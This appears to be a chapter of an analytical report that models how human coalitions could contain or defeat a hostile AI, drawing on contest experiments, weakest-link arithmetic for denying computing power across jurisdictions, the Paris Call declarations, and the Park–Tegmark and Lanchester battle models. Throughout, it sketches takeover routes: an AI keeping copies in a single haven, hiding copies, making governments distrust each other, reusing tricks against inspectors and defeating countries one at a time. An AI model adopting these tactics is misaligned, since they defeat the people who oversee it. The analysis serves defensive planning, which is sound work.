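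The versions of *Brothers in arms* report different results. In the 2010 working paper, Ke and colleagues found no significant drop in the allies' effort when they expected infighting, and the abstract of the January 2011 version repeats this. A conference version (Konrad, Ke and Morath, 2012) and the abstract of the published article report that expected infighting reduces the alliance's joint effort. The later abstracts also report that former allies fight each other harder than strangers do, whereas in the 2010 paper they fought about as hard as the strangers in the fourth version of the experiment, who had never been allies. The abstracts do not explain either change.

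The disagreement about effort may be smaller than it looks. In the 2010 figures, allies who expected infighting each spent 14.9% of the prize, compared with 16.4% in the basic version, a drop too small to be statistically significant. The lone player spent 36.6% instead of 30.5%. Based on these averages, the alliance's chance of winning falls from about 52% to 45%.

*Alliances in the Shadow of Conflict* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) reports a second experiment by the same economists, with 282 students and 24 rounds. Winning allies could either split the prize or fight over it. When the split on offer was equal, 24% of alliance victories led to infighting. In another version, the split was 70/30, and a random draw after the victory decided which ally would get the larger share. Infighting then followed 54.5% of victories, even though the smaller share was worth 135 tokens and the expected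 equilibrium payoff from fighting was only 112.5. Allies seem to have expected this. In a statistical model, an ally's estimated effort against the lone player was 54 tokens with the equal split and 17 tokens lower with the unequal one. Alliances won about 48% of contests with the equal split and 42% with the unequal one.

Expected infighting probably weakens an alliance. In both experiments, it lowered the alliance's chance of winning by five to seven percentage points, less than the 13-point drop in the equilibrium when infighting is certain. But in the model in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019), rivalry between allies makes them more likely to win, because they commit more resources to the conflict and free-ride less.

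A Max Planck Society press release, *Once the conflict is over, solidarity in alliances goes out of the window* (2012), reports that the allies together made only half the lone player's effort, even when they knew they would split the prize peacefully. This would match the equilibrium exactly. In the 2010 data, though, each ally spent about half as much as the lone player. The release may mistakenly give one ally's effort as the pair's, or the data behind the published article may differ from the 2010 data. If pairs usually spent half as much as their opponents, they would win about a third of contests, well below the 48% in the second experiment.

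*Endogenous group formation in experimental contests* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2013) found similar win rates with another 231 students. Alliances won 47.3% of contests when the experimenters imposed them and 48.2% when players had a say in whether to form them. Players in voluntary alliances spent more, but so did their opponents, so these alliances won barely more often.

Players who spent unusually much when fighting alone were less likely to vote for an alliance. Herbst and colleagues think these players may have expected a partner to exploit them, and when the experimenters forced them into alliances, their partners did contribute less. A voluntary coalition against an AI could similarly lose cohesion if its strongest potential members preferred to act alone, even if everyone who joined contributed generously.

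### Larger groups, punishment and talking

Other researchers have found even more effort in larger groups. Sheremeta reviews experiments by Abbink and colleagues (2010) and Ahn and colleagues (2011), in which groups of four fought each other under the same lottery rule, with linear costs. Members spent up to five times the equilibrium amount and free-rode very little. People also overspend in contests between individuals, but by less, with a median excess of 72% across 30 such experiments.

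Both teams also set one person against a group of four. The larger group spent more in total, contrary to the equilibrium with linear costs, and a lone player was unlikely to beat it. Experiments with three players against five had similar results. In one of them, by Kugler and colleagues (2010), each member of the trio should in theory have spent 7.8 tokens and each of the five 2.8 when the winners split the prize equally. The larger group would then have spent 14 tokens in total to the trio's 23.4 and won 37% of the time. In the experiment, the larger group was more likely to win. Sheremeta reports that larger groups won more often in every existing experiment that varied group size, although in some of them each member of the larger group contributed less.

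Costs in these lottery experiments were linear by design, so the extra effort must come from the players' motives. That means it isn't evidence for the quadratic cost curve, under which large alliances do relatively well. If costs in a real conflict are convex, meaning that they rise faster and faster with effort, the two effects might add up, and a large human alliance might do better than either the equations or the experiments suggest. Sheremeta names convex costs as a question for future experiments.

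Groups can also reduce free-riding. When Abbink and colleagues let members pay to punish each other, effort rose to as much as nine times the equilibrium level. Members also cooperate more when they can talk, and a group that can talk often behaves like a single player. A group leader who benefits from high effort can get it by recommending it. Splitting the prize in proportion to effort, instead of equally, makes members contribute more, as the equations predict.

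Economists often treat these results as bad news, because two groups that both become more united waste more money fighting over the same prize. The results are more encouraging for a conflict with an AI that is already fully united, because only the human side can become more united, and overspending would be a minor problem if the alternative were losing everything.

A common budget could remove free-riding. In *Do groups fight more?* (2023), Ke, Morath and Seelos made group members agree on a joint effort and share both its cost and the prize equally, so nobody could save money by contributing less than the others. In equilibrium, a group of any size spends exactly as much as a single player competing for the same total prize. States could similarly agree on a joint defence budget to which each owes a fixed share. They would still have to agree on the total, and free-riding would return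 if a state refused to pay its share.

Pledges alone seem weaker. In one version of the second Munich experiment, allies had to announce publicly whether they would split the prize peacefully if they won. They promised to do so 89% of the time, but infighting followed 25% of victories, about the same as without promises. The players changed partners between rounds, so breaking a promise did little harm to a player's reputation. States deal with each other for decades and have more to lose from a broken promise.

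### From ten euros to survival

The prize in the later Munich experiments was worth ten euros. Doubling the prize in *Brothers in arms* roughly doubled effort, so the extra effort doesn't come only from a fixed amount of fun that stops mattering when the prize grows. Still, these stakes are far smaller than in a conflict where countries might have to give up half their income or send people to die. People who give up a few euros out of loyalty to a stranger may not stay loyal when they could lose that much. On the other hand, a shared threat of death may create much stronger loyalty than a shared chance of winning a few euros. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

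Group size is probably a bigger gap. Most of the groups had between two and six members. When two allies split a prize and costs are linear, they should lose half their relative strength to free-riding, and the Munich pairs made up the whole loss. A hundred allies should lose 99%, and to match a single opponent, each would have to behave as if a hundredth of the prize were worth as much as all of it. Members of large groups also find it harder to see who is shirking, which makes punishment less effective. It would be reckless to apply the cohesion of about 1 found in pairs of students to the world's governments.

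The lone players were not ideal stand-ins for an AI either. *Fight Alone or Together?* (Ke, 2013) compared contests between three individuals with contests in which two of the three were allies. The allies shared the prize, or the chance of winning it, in proportion to their efforts, so they had no reason to free-ride, and each player's equilibrium effort was 100 tokens in every version. Even so, lone players who faced an alliance often dropped out or cut their effort sharply. Ke suggests that people need to belong and feel disadvantaged when others are in a group. An AI might not be discouraged this way, in which case the laboratory results overstate how well alliances would do against it.

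In the basic version of *Brothers in arms*, the lone player spent 137 tokens against allies who spent 148, although spending about 110 would have earned the most money. The alliance would then have won about 57% of the time instead of 52%. A calculating opponent with the same stake could therefore be easier to beat than a competitive student, if it cared about how much it spent. But an AI that cared about winning and had no other use for its resources would spend everything it could.

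The lone player could also only choose a number. A real adversary could offer one ally a separate deal or try to make the allies distrust each other. In the public-announcement version of the second Munich experiment, when some players declared that they would fight over the spoils, their partners' effort against the common opponent fell by about 31 tokens, from about 55. An AI that could make two governments suspect each other in the same way might halve their contributions without fighting either of them.

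## Containing an AI across many countries: when the weakest member decides

Humans could try to defeat a hostile AI by denying it the computers it needs to run. Governments would have to shut down the data centres it used, and cloud companies would have to refuse to serve it. Nearly every country would have to take part, because an AI that lost its computers in Europe could keep running from a copy in Asia. An ally that did only half of what it promised might therefore cause the whole effort to fail, whereas in a war of production or firepower the alliance would lose only half of that ally's contribution.

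### Sums, weakest links and rules in between

How much one laggard lowers cohesion depends on whether members' efforts add up (a sum), only the lowest effort counts (a weakest link) or only the highest does (a best shot). Suppose nine of ten equal members give full effort and the tenth gives a tenth of what it could. Cohesion is then 0.91 under the sum, 1 under the best shot and 0.10 under the weakest link, where nine tenths of the other members' effort is wasted.

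Many real tasks probably fall somewhere between these rules. For the general case, Sheremeta points to Kolmar and Rommeswinkel (2013), who use a formula with a constant *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how easily one member's effort can replace another's. Let x_i be the share of its potential that member i delivers. For N equal members, and scaled so that full effort from everyone gives 1, the formula is

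c = ((x_1^ρ + … + x_N^ρ) / N)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 1 it is infinite and the formula is the sum. At ρ = −1 it is one half and the formula becomes the harmonic mean, which gives low values much more weight than an ordinary average does. In the example, the harmonic mean is 10 / (9 + 10), or 0.53. As ρ falls without limit, the elasticity approaches zero and the formula approaches the weakest link. As ρ rises far above 1, the formula approaches the best shot, although the elasticity loses its usual meaning there.

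With a resource ratio R of 10, the one laggard has these effects on the human chance of winning:

| Rule | Cohesion | Chance at d = 1 | Chance at d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 1 | 91% | 99.9% |
| Sum | 0.91 | 90% | 99.9% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.53 | 84% | 99.3% |
| Weakest link | 0.10 | 50% | 50% |

Break-even cohesion c* is the same under every rule, but what members must contribute to reach it differs widely. At R = 10 and d = 2, humans need a cohesion of 0.30 for a 90% chance. Under the sum, seven of the ten members could stay out if the other three gave everything. Under the weakest link, all ten must deliver at least 30% of their potential, while under the best shot only one must. Under the harmonic mean, one member could drop to about 4% of its potential if the others gave everything, but a member that gave nothing would reduce the group's force to zero.

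Under most rules, one laggard has little effect on the cohesion of a large group. If one of 200 members contributes a tenth of its potential and the rest contribute fully, cohesion is 0.96 under the harmonic mean but 0.10 under the weakest-link rule.

### Two hundred jurisdictions

The world has roughly 200 jurisdictions. Suppose containment fails if even one of them lets the AI keep running, and each one independently succeeds in stopping it with probability q. The chance that all of them succeed is q^200, which is only 13% when q is 99%. On average two jurisdictions fail, so a cohesion score that averaged across jurisdictions would be 0.99 and look excellent, even though containment would probably fail. For a 90% chance of containment, each jurisdiction must succeed with a probability of about 99.95%, which allows a failure chance of about 1 in 1,900.

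Neither R nor d appears in this calculation. Humans could have a hundred times the AI's resources and still fail, because the resources help only if they reach the leak. Suppose 190 jurisdictions are certain to hold and the other ten each hold with probability 80%. The average is again 99%, but the chance that all hold is 11%. Raising each of those ten to 99% would increase that chance to 90%, while more spending in the other 190 would not change it. A rich country might therefore gain more by paying for controls in a poor one than by tightening its own.

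The result is very sensitive to what the AI needs:

- If it can only run in large data centres and 20 countries have them, a reliability of 99% each gives an 82% chance of containment. If it can run on ordinary computers scattered across the internet, there are far more than 200 places to check.
- If it needs computers in at least five countries before it becomes dangerous, humans can afford four failures. The chance of success at 99% each is then 95% instead of 13%.
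- If other countries can catch nine leaks in ten from outside, perhaps by cutting a country's network links, each jurisdiction's effective reliability rises to 99.9% and the chance of containment to 82%.

A single haven may not be enough for an AI that needs a lot of computing power, so 13% looks too pessimistic for such a system. But it would be hard to know in advance how many havens are enough, and more efficient software could reduce how many the AI needs.

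### When one success is enough

The arithmetic reverses for a best-shot task, where one success is enough. Suppose 200 laboratories are looking for a cure for an engineered disease, each with an independent 5% chance of finding one. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.95^200, or about one in 28,500. If 155 dropped out, the remaining 45 would still have a 90% chance of finding a cure.

The reliability that each of 200 members needs is p^(1/200) when all must succeed and 1 − (1 − p)^(1/200) when one must, where p is the chance of success that the group wants:

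| Group's chance of success | Each member's chance if all must succeed | Each member's chance if one must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.65% | 0.35% |
| 90% | 99.95% | 1.14% |
| 99% | 99.995% | 2.28% |

For the group to have a 90% chance of success, each member can fail only about one time in 1,900 if every member must succeed, but almost 99 times in 100 if one success is enough. A task that is a weakest link for humans is often a best shot for the AI, which needs only one gap in containment. The reverse happens when discovering one hidden copy of the AI would expose a whole plot. If each of a thousand copies independently has a 99.9% chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 37%.

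The rules also change the incentive to free-ride. A laboratory's own attempt at a cure matters only if the other 199 fail, which is so unlikely that a selfish laboratory would leave the work to them. A country's controls on computing power matter only if the controls in the other 199 countries all hold. That happens 14% of the time if each of the others is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each is 99.95% reliable. A government therefore has good reason to pay for its own controls only if it trusts everyone else's.

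In the laboratory experiments that Sheremeta reviews, groups free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and produce the most total effort when members' efforts are summed. The best-shot rule draws the highest relative effort from the strongest players. The low free-riding under the weakest-link rule is mildly encouraging for containment, but the laboratory groups were small. A government can't hope that 199 others will all do their part as easily as someone in a group of four can reasonably hope it of the other three.

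### Failures with a common cause

Both calculations assume independence, which is unlikely to hold. Many countries buy the same security software and copy each other's rules, and many laboratories try the same ideas.

For a weakest-link task, correlation between members' failures helps if each member's reliability stays the same, because the failures then occur together more often and fewer cases contain any failure. If 200 jurisdictions, each 99% reliable, failed independently, containment would succeed 13% of the time. If they always held or failed together, it would succeed 99% of the time. In an intermediate case, a shared flaw has a 0.5% chance of making all of them fail, and independent local failures make up the rest of each one's 1% failure rate. Containment then succeeds 36% of the time.

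In a best-shot task, correlation lowers the group's chance of success. Suppose every laboratory uses the same approach, which has a 50% chance of being unworkable, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of success if the approach can work. Each laboratory still succeeds 5% of the time, but the group's chance falls from nearly 100%, if the laboratories were independent, to 50%. Adding more laboratories that use the same approach won't raise it, but paying a few to try a different approach might.

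Shared flaws may not make containment more likely, because they usually add to local failures rather than replace them one for one. Adding a 5% chance of a global failure to the original 200 jurisdictions lowers the chance of containment from 13.4% to 12.7%. A hostile AI would also look for shared flaws, and if a trick fooled one government's inspectors, it could reuse that trick against the rest.

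### Which tasks are which

In fighting and industrial production, countries' contributions roughly add up, since one country's drones can stand in for another's. Keeping dangerous models out of the wrong hands depends more on the weakest link, because a thief needs to steal the model from only one company. Preventing a hostile AI from arising at all may work the same way, if the least careful developer with enough computing power can build one.

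Research is the clearest example of a best-shot problem, because one success is enough if whoever succeeds shares the result. Using the result often takes more people. One programmer can write the patch for a software flaw, but if a single unpatched machine is enough to let the AI into a network, everybody on that network has to install it. A vaccine, by contrast, still helps when some people refuse it, because each vaccinated person adds some protection.

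Detection also looks like a best shot, because one alert evaluator can warn everyone, but false alarms take away part of that advantage. If 200 monitoring teams each have a 1% chance of raising a false alarm in a given year, there is an 87% chance of at least one. Governments would soon stop acting on single warnings and wait for several teams to agree, which would delay their response.

A full defence would involve all of these, probably in sequence. Someone has to notice the AI, others have to believe the warning, and then many parties have to cut off its computers. Success at a best-shot stage doesn't make up for failure at a later weakest-link stage.

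### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is a recent test of how far states and companies coordinate. French President Emmanuel Macron brought the declaration to a meeting of about 50 participants on 9 November 2026, but the list of signers is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. Technomedia's *Appel de Paris* (2026), a French journalist's account, counts twelve states on the French presidency's list of 10 November but reports that Japan and the United Kingdom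 attended without signing. The declaration was open to new endorsements, which may explain why the list of states grew but doesn't easily explain why the sources disagree about Japan and the United Kingdom.

The most important non-signatories of the Paris Call were the United States, China, Google and Meta, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Technomedia adds xAI to the list and points out that Google, Meta and xAI had all made safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

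According to the Government of the Netherlands' text, signers commit to a common framework for testing the most advanced models and to publishing non-sensitive results in a shared public repository. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The wording on warnings is more tentative. Signers recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

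None of this commits anyone to deny computing power to a hostile AI. The closest commitment is a promise by developers to build mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use. Those mechanisms could stop an AI before it escaped, but not a copy running on someone else's computers.

One way to score the membership under each rule is to assume that every signer makes full effort and every non-signer makes a tenth of that. This is generous, because a signature does not guarantee effort. Non-signers do make some effort. For example, the European Union's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to run standardised tests and report serious incidents, as Technomedia notes. The table counts all states equally, with twelve of 200 as signers. For companies, it uses six large American developers, of which Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI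 signed and Google, Meta and xAI did not.

| Rule | Cohesion, states | Cohesion, companies |
|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weakest link | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The same signatures look like perfect coordination for one kind of task and a 90% loss for another. Weighting every country equally in the sum is also unrealistic. Suppose the United States and China hold 80% of the world's AI computing power, the twelve signers 5% and everyone else 15%. If the two large powers joined, cohesion under the sum would rise from about 0.15 to 0.87. If all the smaller countries joined instead, it would reach only 0.28. Under the weakest link, cohesion would stay at 0.10 in both cases.

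CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, had already promoted a stronger alternative, which *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Pillay, 2025) describes as an international agreement to ban or strictly limit the most dangerous AI behaviours and uses. Technomedia objects that the Paris text has no timetable or sanctions and doesn't specify how independent experts would get access to models. It also asks who could force a company to delay a launch if a test revealed a danger. In Seoul, companies had at least promised not to develop or deploy a model in extreme cases where they couldn't bring its risk below a threshold they had set themselves.

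The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) argues that no state, company or international organisation can manage these risks alone, and that earlier agreements have laid the groundwork for practical cooperation. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants backed independent public assessments, faster alerts after serious incidents and accountability for developers. Even without sanctions, an authority could use comparable test results to compare companies and follow a risk from one version of a model to the next.

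Both sides have a point, because they seem to have different tasks in mind. A dozen states and ten companies can do a lot of good by sharing test results and warnings, and outsiders can read a public repository without signing anything. Voluntary promises from only some of the parties help much less with stopping a dangerous launch or denying an AI a haven. Unfortunately, the passage on warnings, where a small membership could achieve the most, is also one of the vaguest.

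Broader declarations exist, but they require less of their signers. In February 2025, 58 countries, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom, endorsed open, inclusive and ethical AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission on 21 September, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. The leaders' call urges mandatory testing by companies before deployment, and common standards and shared reports of serious incidents among governments, but it doesn't commit its signers to these steps. The Paris Call, in which signers make commitments themselves, began with six states. The texts differed, and so did the countries invited to sign them,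 so the shrinking numbers are only weak evidence that fewer countries sign as commitments become more specific.

The September call also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and convene states when an AI passes a capability threshold. Containment would probably need something like it. A government has little reason to enforce strict controls unless it can tell whether the other 199 are enforcing theirs, and it can't find that out alone.

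## Defeat one at a time: the Park–Tegmark battle model and Lanchester's law

A hostile AI could attack one country while the others wait to see what happens, then move on to the next. Even with ten times the AI's resources (a resource ratio R of 10), humans might then face a series of close or losing fights. How many separate parts the human side can tolerate depends mainly on whether the AI recovers between fights. If it does, ten to twenty parts are already dangerous at this ratio. If its losses add up, humans can probably tolerate about a hundred.

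The model in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) gives the more worrying answer. Park and Tegmark built it to describe a political struggle between a movement of artists, writers and other workers who want to restrict AI to uses that help people do their jobs, and a movement, backed by AI companies, that wants AI to replace human work without such restrictions. The "battles" are lawsuits, strikes and fights over regulation, and no hostile AI takes part. Applying the model to a war with an AI is an extension, but not a very strained one, since Park and Tegmark also use it to describe the Napoleonic Wars. They support the model with historical illustrations and didn't fit it to data.

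### A front that moves one step at a time

The battlefields form a line, with the AI at one end and the k parts of the human side stretching away from it. The war starts at the border between the AI and the nearest human part. Each battle moves the front one step towards the loser, and the war ends when the front reaches either end of the line. In Park and Tegmark's drawing of the Napoleonic Wars, France is at one end and the current battlefield is between Prussia and Poland.

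Mathematicians call this process the gambler's ruin. Two gamblers bet one chip at a time until one has none left. Humans start with k chips, and the AI starts with n, one for each of its parts.

Each side spreads its strength equally over its parts, and only one part from each side fights at a time. The human odds of winning a battle, with decisiveness d, are therefore

y = (nR / k)^d

Park and Tegmark write m for k, and s for 1/R, because they measure the opponent's strength relative to the movement's. Their "randomness parameter" is 1/d. With x = 1/y for the AI's odds in a battle, the human chance of winning the war is

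P = (1 − x^k) / (1 − x^(k + n))

or k / (k + n) if the battles are even. Against a united AI, n is 1, and the formula becomes much simpler. The human odds of winning the war are then

y + y² + … + y^k

The case of two parts shows where this comes from. At R = 10 and d = 1, each part has five times the AI's strength and wins a battle with probability 5/6. If the nearer part wins, the war is over. If it loses, the farther part has to fight, and winning there only returns the front to where it started. The chance P of winning the war therefore satisfies P = 5/6 + (1/6) × (5/6) × P, which gives 30/31, or 97%. The odds are 30 to 1, which is 5 + 5².

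| Human parts | Chance of winning the war, d = 1 | d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 91% | 91% |
| 15 | 67% | 30% |
| 20 | 50% | 13% |
| 50 | 20% | 1% |

At R = 10, humans have at least a 90% chance of winning when split into up to ten parts, provided d is at least 1. At lower values of d, luck matters more, and even a united humanity can have less than a 90% chance (76% at d = 0.5). Humans' chance falls to 50% at twenty parts if d is 1, and at twelve or thirteen if d is 3. At d = 1, it never reaches 99%, even if humanity is united. Once there are clearly more than ten parts, the chance at d = 1 is close to R/k, so doubling the number of parts roughly halves it.

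The AI's unity matters as much as humanity's disunity. If the AI also splits into two parts, humans in twenty parts have a 91% chance of winning instead of 50%, because every battle is now even and the AI has only two parts to lose, while humans have twenty.

### Why a few parts do better than one

Surprisingly, humanity does better split into four or five parts than united, because it can lose a battle and keep fighting. If humanity is united, a single battle decides the war, and humans lose it one time in eleven at d = 1. With four parts, humans win each battle only 71% of the time, but the AI has to push the front back four steps to win the war, while humans need to push it only one step the other way.

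This is mostly an artefact of using one number for both how thinly humans spread their strength and how many defeats they can survive. Suppose a united humanity could also fall back three times and fight again with its whole force each time. It would then win 99.99% of the time at d = 1, compared with 98% for four separate parts. Having somewhere to retreat to helps, and humans can have that while united.

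The result may still be partly right, because separate parts don't usually share all their passwords, power grids and commanders, so a single disaster is less likely to destroy all of them. A world government that put every defence system under one command might risk losing everything in one battle. The model can't show how much separation helps, because it treats division and depth as the same thing.

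Park and Tegmark also allow battles to be easier or harder on one's own ground. Suppose defending human territory doubles the human odds there. Twenty parts then have a 91% chance at d = 1 instead of 50%. If attacking is easier and the human odds on home ground halve, the chance drops to 40%. The defender's advantage can therefore matter as much as halving the number of parts. Nobody knows whether attacking or defending would be easier in a conflict fought largely through computer networks.

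### When unity is best, and who pays for it

Park and Tegmark prove that if the opponent is strong enough, humans do best as a single part, and their chance of winning falls steadily towards zero as the number of parts grows. A united AI at d = 1 is strong enough when R is below 2. With R = 1.5, humans win 60% of the time as one part, 57% as two and 30% as five. When R is above 2, humans do better split into any number of parts between one and R than they do united, but worse if they split into more than R.

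Even when unity helps everybody, somebody has to pay for it. In the model, each member pays a cost c if the human side merges from k₀ parts into a smaller number, k₁. Victory brings each member a benefit b in every later period, which the member discounts at a rate r. A member accepts the merger if

b / (e^r − 1) × (P(k₁) − P(k₀)) > c

where e is the base of natural logarithms. The first factor is the present value of victory, and the second is how much the merger improves the chance of it.

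At R = 10 and d = 1, merging twenty parts into ten raises the chance of victory by 41 percentage points, so members agree if victory is worth more than 2.4 times what they give up by merging. Merging ten into five adds only 7.5 points, so victory must be worth about 13 times what they give up. A member who discounts the future at 5% a year would give up about eight years of the benefits of victory for the first merger, but one who discounts it at 50% a year would give up less than eight months.

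Members may also misjudge the enemy. A complacent member, in Park and Tegmark's terms, believes that R is 100, thinks humans will win anyway, and sees no point in sacrificing anything for a merger. A defeatist member believes that R is 1, expects the merger to raise the chance of victory from 5% to 10%, and would make the sacrifice only if victory were worth twenty times as much. Willingness to unite is highest among people who think the war could go either way, so a warning about AI that is frightening enough to cure complacency could produce defeatism instead.

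Any member can veto the merger, so nobody can benefit from the others' unity without joining. This makes the decision simpler than the free-riding problem in alliances. Real coalitions can form without the holdouts, who then benefit without contributing, but they also don't collapse because one member out of twenty refuses to join. Park and Tegmark's condition is best read as a test of whether uniting is worthwhile for a member who knows that the outcome depends on their decision.

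Park and Tegmark's historical examples show that opponents do exploit division, in politics as well as war. In their account, the packaging industry created Keep America Beautiful, an anti-littering group whose campaigns divided environmentalists between cleaning up waste and getting companies to produce less of it. But they chose cases in which the divided side lost, so the examples can't show how often division leads to defeat. Divided opponents can also recover. Napoleon defeated Austria in 1805, Prussia in 1806 and Austria again in 1809, but in 1813 both fought alongside Russia and Sweden at Leipzig and beat him. The model allows defeated parts to return, but it leaves out the possibility that they learn to fight together.

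### Lanchester's square law

In Park and Tegmark's model, the AI enters every battle at full strength, no matter how many it has already fought. In 1914, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed equations in which fighting wears both sides down. MacKay (2005) derives them clearly in *Lanchester combat models*. Here, humans have H units and the AI has A. The symbol e now stands for the AI's quality advantage, so each AI unit is e times as effective as a human unit. Every unit can aim at any enemy unit.

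1. In a short time, humans lose units in proportion to eA, and the AI loses them in proportion to H.
2. Dividing one rate by the other gives dH/dA = eA/H, or H dH = eA dA.
3. Integrating both sides shows that H² − eA² stays the same throughout the battle.

Only one side's numbers can reach zero, so the side with the greater fighting strength wins. Under the *square law*, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also gives the enemy more targets to deal with.

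Now suppose the human side fights in k equal parts, one after another. Each part removes (H/k)² from the AI's strength before the AI destroys it, so all k parts together remove H²/k. Humans lose if this is less than eA², which means that the break-even number of parts is

k = R² / e

With R = 10 and equal quality, humanity can be split into 100 parts before the AI can beat them all one at a time. The limit falls to 25 parts if each AI unit is four times as effective as a human one, and to ten if it is ten times as effective. At e = 100, even a united humanity only draws. The limit also shrinks quickly as the AI gains resources, from 9,801 parts at R = 99 to nine at R = 3 with equal quality.

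Dividing a force into k parts has the same effect as shrinking a united force to 1/√k of its size, so its cohesion, c, is 1/√k. A force split into a hundred parts has a cohesion of 0.10, the same value that gives an even chance of winning in the contest formula at R = 10. Lanchester's equations are deterministic, though, so the side that is ahead always wins.

In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units as green, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins if it fights as one force, since 2² is more than 3. If green can fight the two halves of the red army one at a time, green wins and keeps 58% of its units.

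Two of Park and Tegmark's military examples give enough numbers to try this calculation. In Napoleon's first Italian campaign, in 1796–97, 38,000 French troops faced 52,000 Piedmontese and Austrians. If soldiers on both sides were equally effective, the French would have lost to the united force. Against two armies of 26,000 in turn, they would have won with about 9,600 men left. The split didn't have to be even, but if the smaller army had fewer than about 19,000 men, the larger one would have been too strong for the French to beat both.

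The second example is harder to explain with the square law. In Operation Compass, 36,000 British-led troops defeated 150,000 Italians in North Africa, who held defensive positions too far apart to support each other. The Italians outnumbered the British 4.2 to one, so under the square law, with troops of equal quality, they could have fought in 17 separate parts and still won. If they fought in five parts, the British needed to be about 3.5 times as effective to win. The British also took 130,000 Italians prisoner, so much of the damage was not attrition.

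An alliance of several governments can also fight as fewer parts than one badly organised state. In the First Balkan War of 1912–13, Bulgaria, Greece, Montenegro and Serbia beat the Ottoman Empire, which had split its field armies into groups.

Fighting in separate places weakens humans only when the AI can concentrate on one part of their forces while the others are idle. MacKay points out that if both sides divide their forces in the same way and fight several identical battles at once, the result is the same as in one big battle. Twenty governments that all attack on the same day, without ever speaking to each other, might do nearly as well as a united army.

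### Exponents from Kursk and the Ardennes

The square law holds only if every unit can find a target and aim at it. When gunners fire blindly into an area, their hits also depend on how many enemies are there. Fighting strength is then proportional to numbers rather than their square. Under this *linear law*, an army split into k parts that fight one after another destroys exactly as much of the enemy as it would undivided.

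A general version raises numbers to an exponent a. With equal quality, the break-even number of parts is then

k = R^(a / (a − 1))

At R = 10, this limit is about 32 parts for a = 3, 100 for a = 2 and 1,000 for a = 1.5. According to *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026), the early theorist Osipov considered a relation with an exponent of 1.5. As the exponent a approaches 1, the limit grows without bound, and below 1 a divided side would do better than a united one.

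A low exponent also has a disadvantage for humans, because it makes quality matter more relative to numbers. A united humanity wins if R^a is greater than e. At R = 10, the AI must be a hundred times as effective to match humanity under the square law, but only ten times as effective under the linear law. MacKay argues that a small, technologically superior force may benefit from something like the linear law even when both sides aim their fire, because it has targets everywhere while its opponents can't all fire on it.

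*Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* also covers guerrilla and mixed models, in which the two sides can have different exponents. Suppose an AI hides its copies and machines, so that humans have to fire blindly while it can aim at them. The human exponent is then 2 and the AI's is 1. Dividing the human side k ways still cuts its strength k-fold, but the AI can scatter as widely as it likes without losing any strength. This seems to describe a war against hidden software more naturally than a model of two armies shooting at each other in the open.

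Historical data have not settled which exponent is realistic. Fitting the equations requires daily strengths and losses for both sides, and Bracken (1995), in *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, notes that such records are very rare. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) likewise finds little testing compared with the amount of theory. In the best-known early success, J. H. Engel's 1954 study of Iwo Jima, the square law fitted American losses reasonably well, but Engel had daily strengths for only the American side, and other versions of the equations could also have fitted.

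Later work concentrated on two campaigns of the Second World War, the German offensive in the Ardennes and the tank battle of Kursk. Dinges (2001), in *Exploring the Validation of Lanchester Equations for the Battle of Kursk*, reviews these studies and adds new fits. The usual method is to combine soldiers, tanks, armoured carriers and guns into one measure of strength. Researchers then estimate one exponent for how losses depend on the enemy's strength and another for how they depend on one's own. The exponent a is 1 plus the first minus the second. It varies enormously:

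| Fit | Exponent a | Break-even parts at R = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ardennes, Bracken's four models | 0.6 to 1.6 | 464 at the highest exponent, no limit at 1 or below |
| Kursk, all units, regression | 3.4 | 26 |
| Kursk, all units, grid search | −0.9 | no limit |
| Kursk, fighting units only, grid search | 2.2 | 68 |
| Kursk, fighting units only, regression | −0.1 | no limit |

The four Kursk rows come from the same battle. Each pair uses the same data, fitted once by grid search and once by regression on logarithms, and the two methods give different exponents. When the data are limited to units that were actually fighting, one method implies that concentration is very valuable, while the other implies that numerical superiority is useless. The exponent depends too much on the method to base a safety margin on it.

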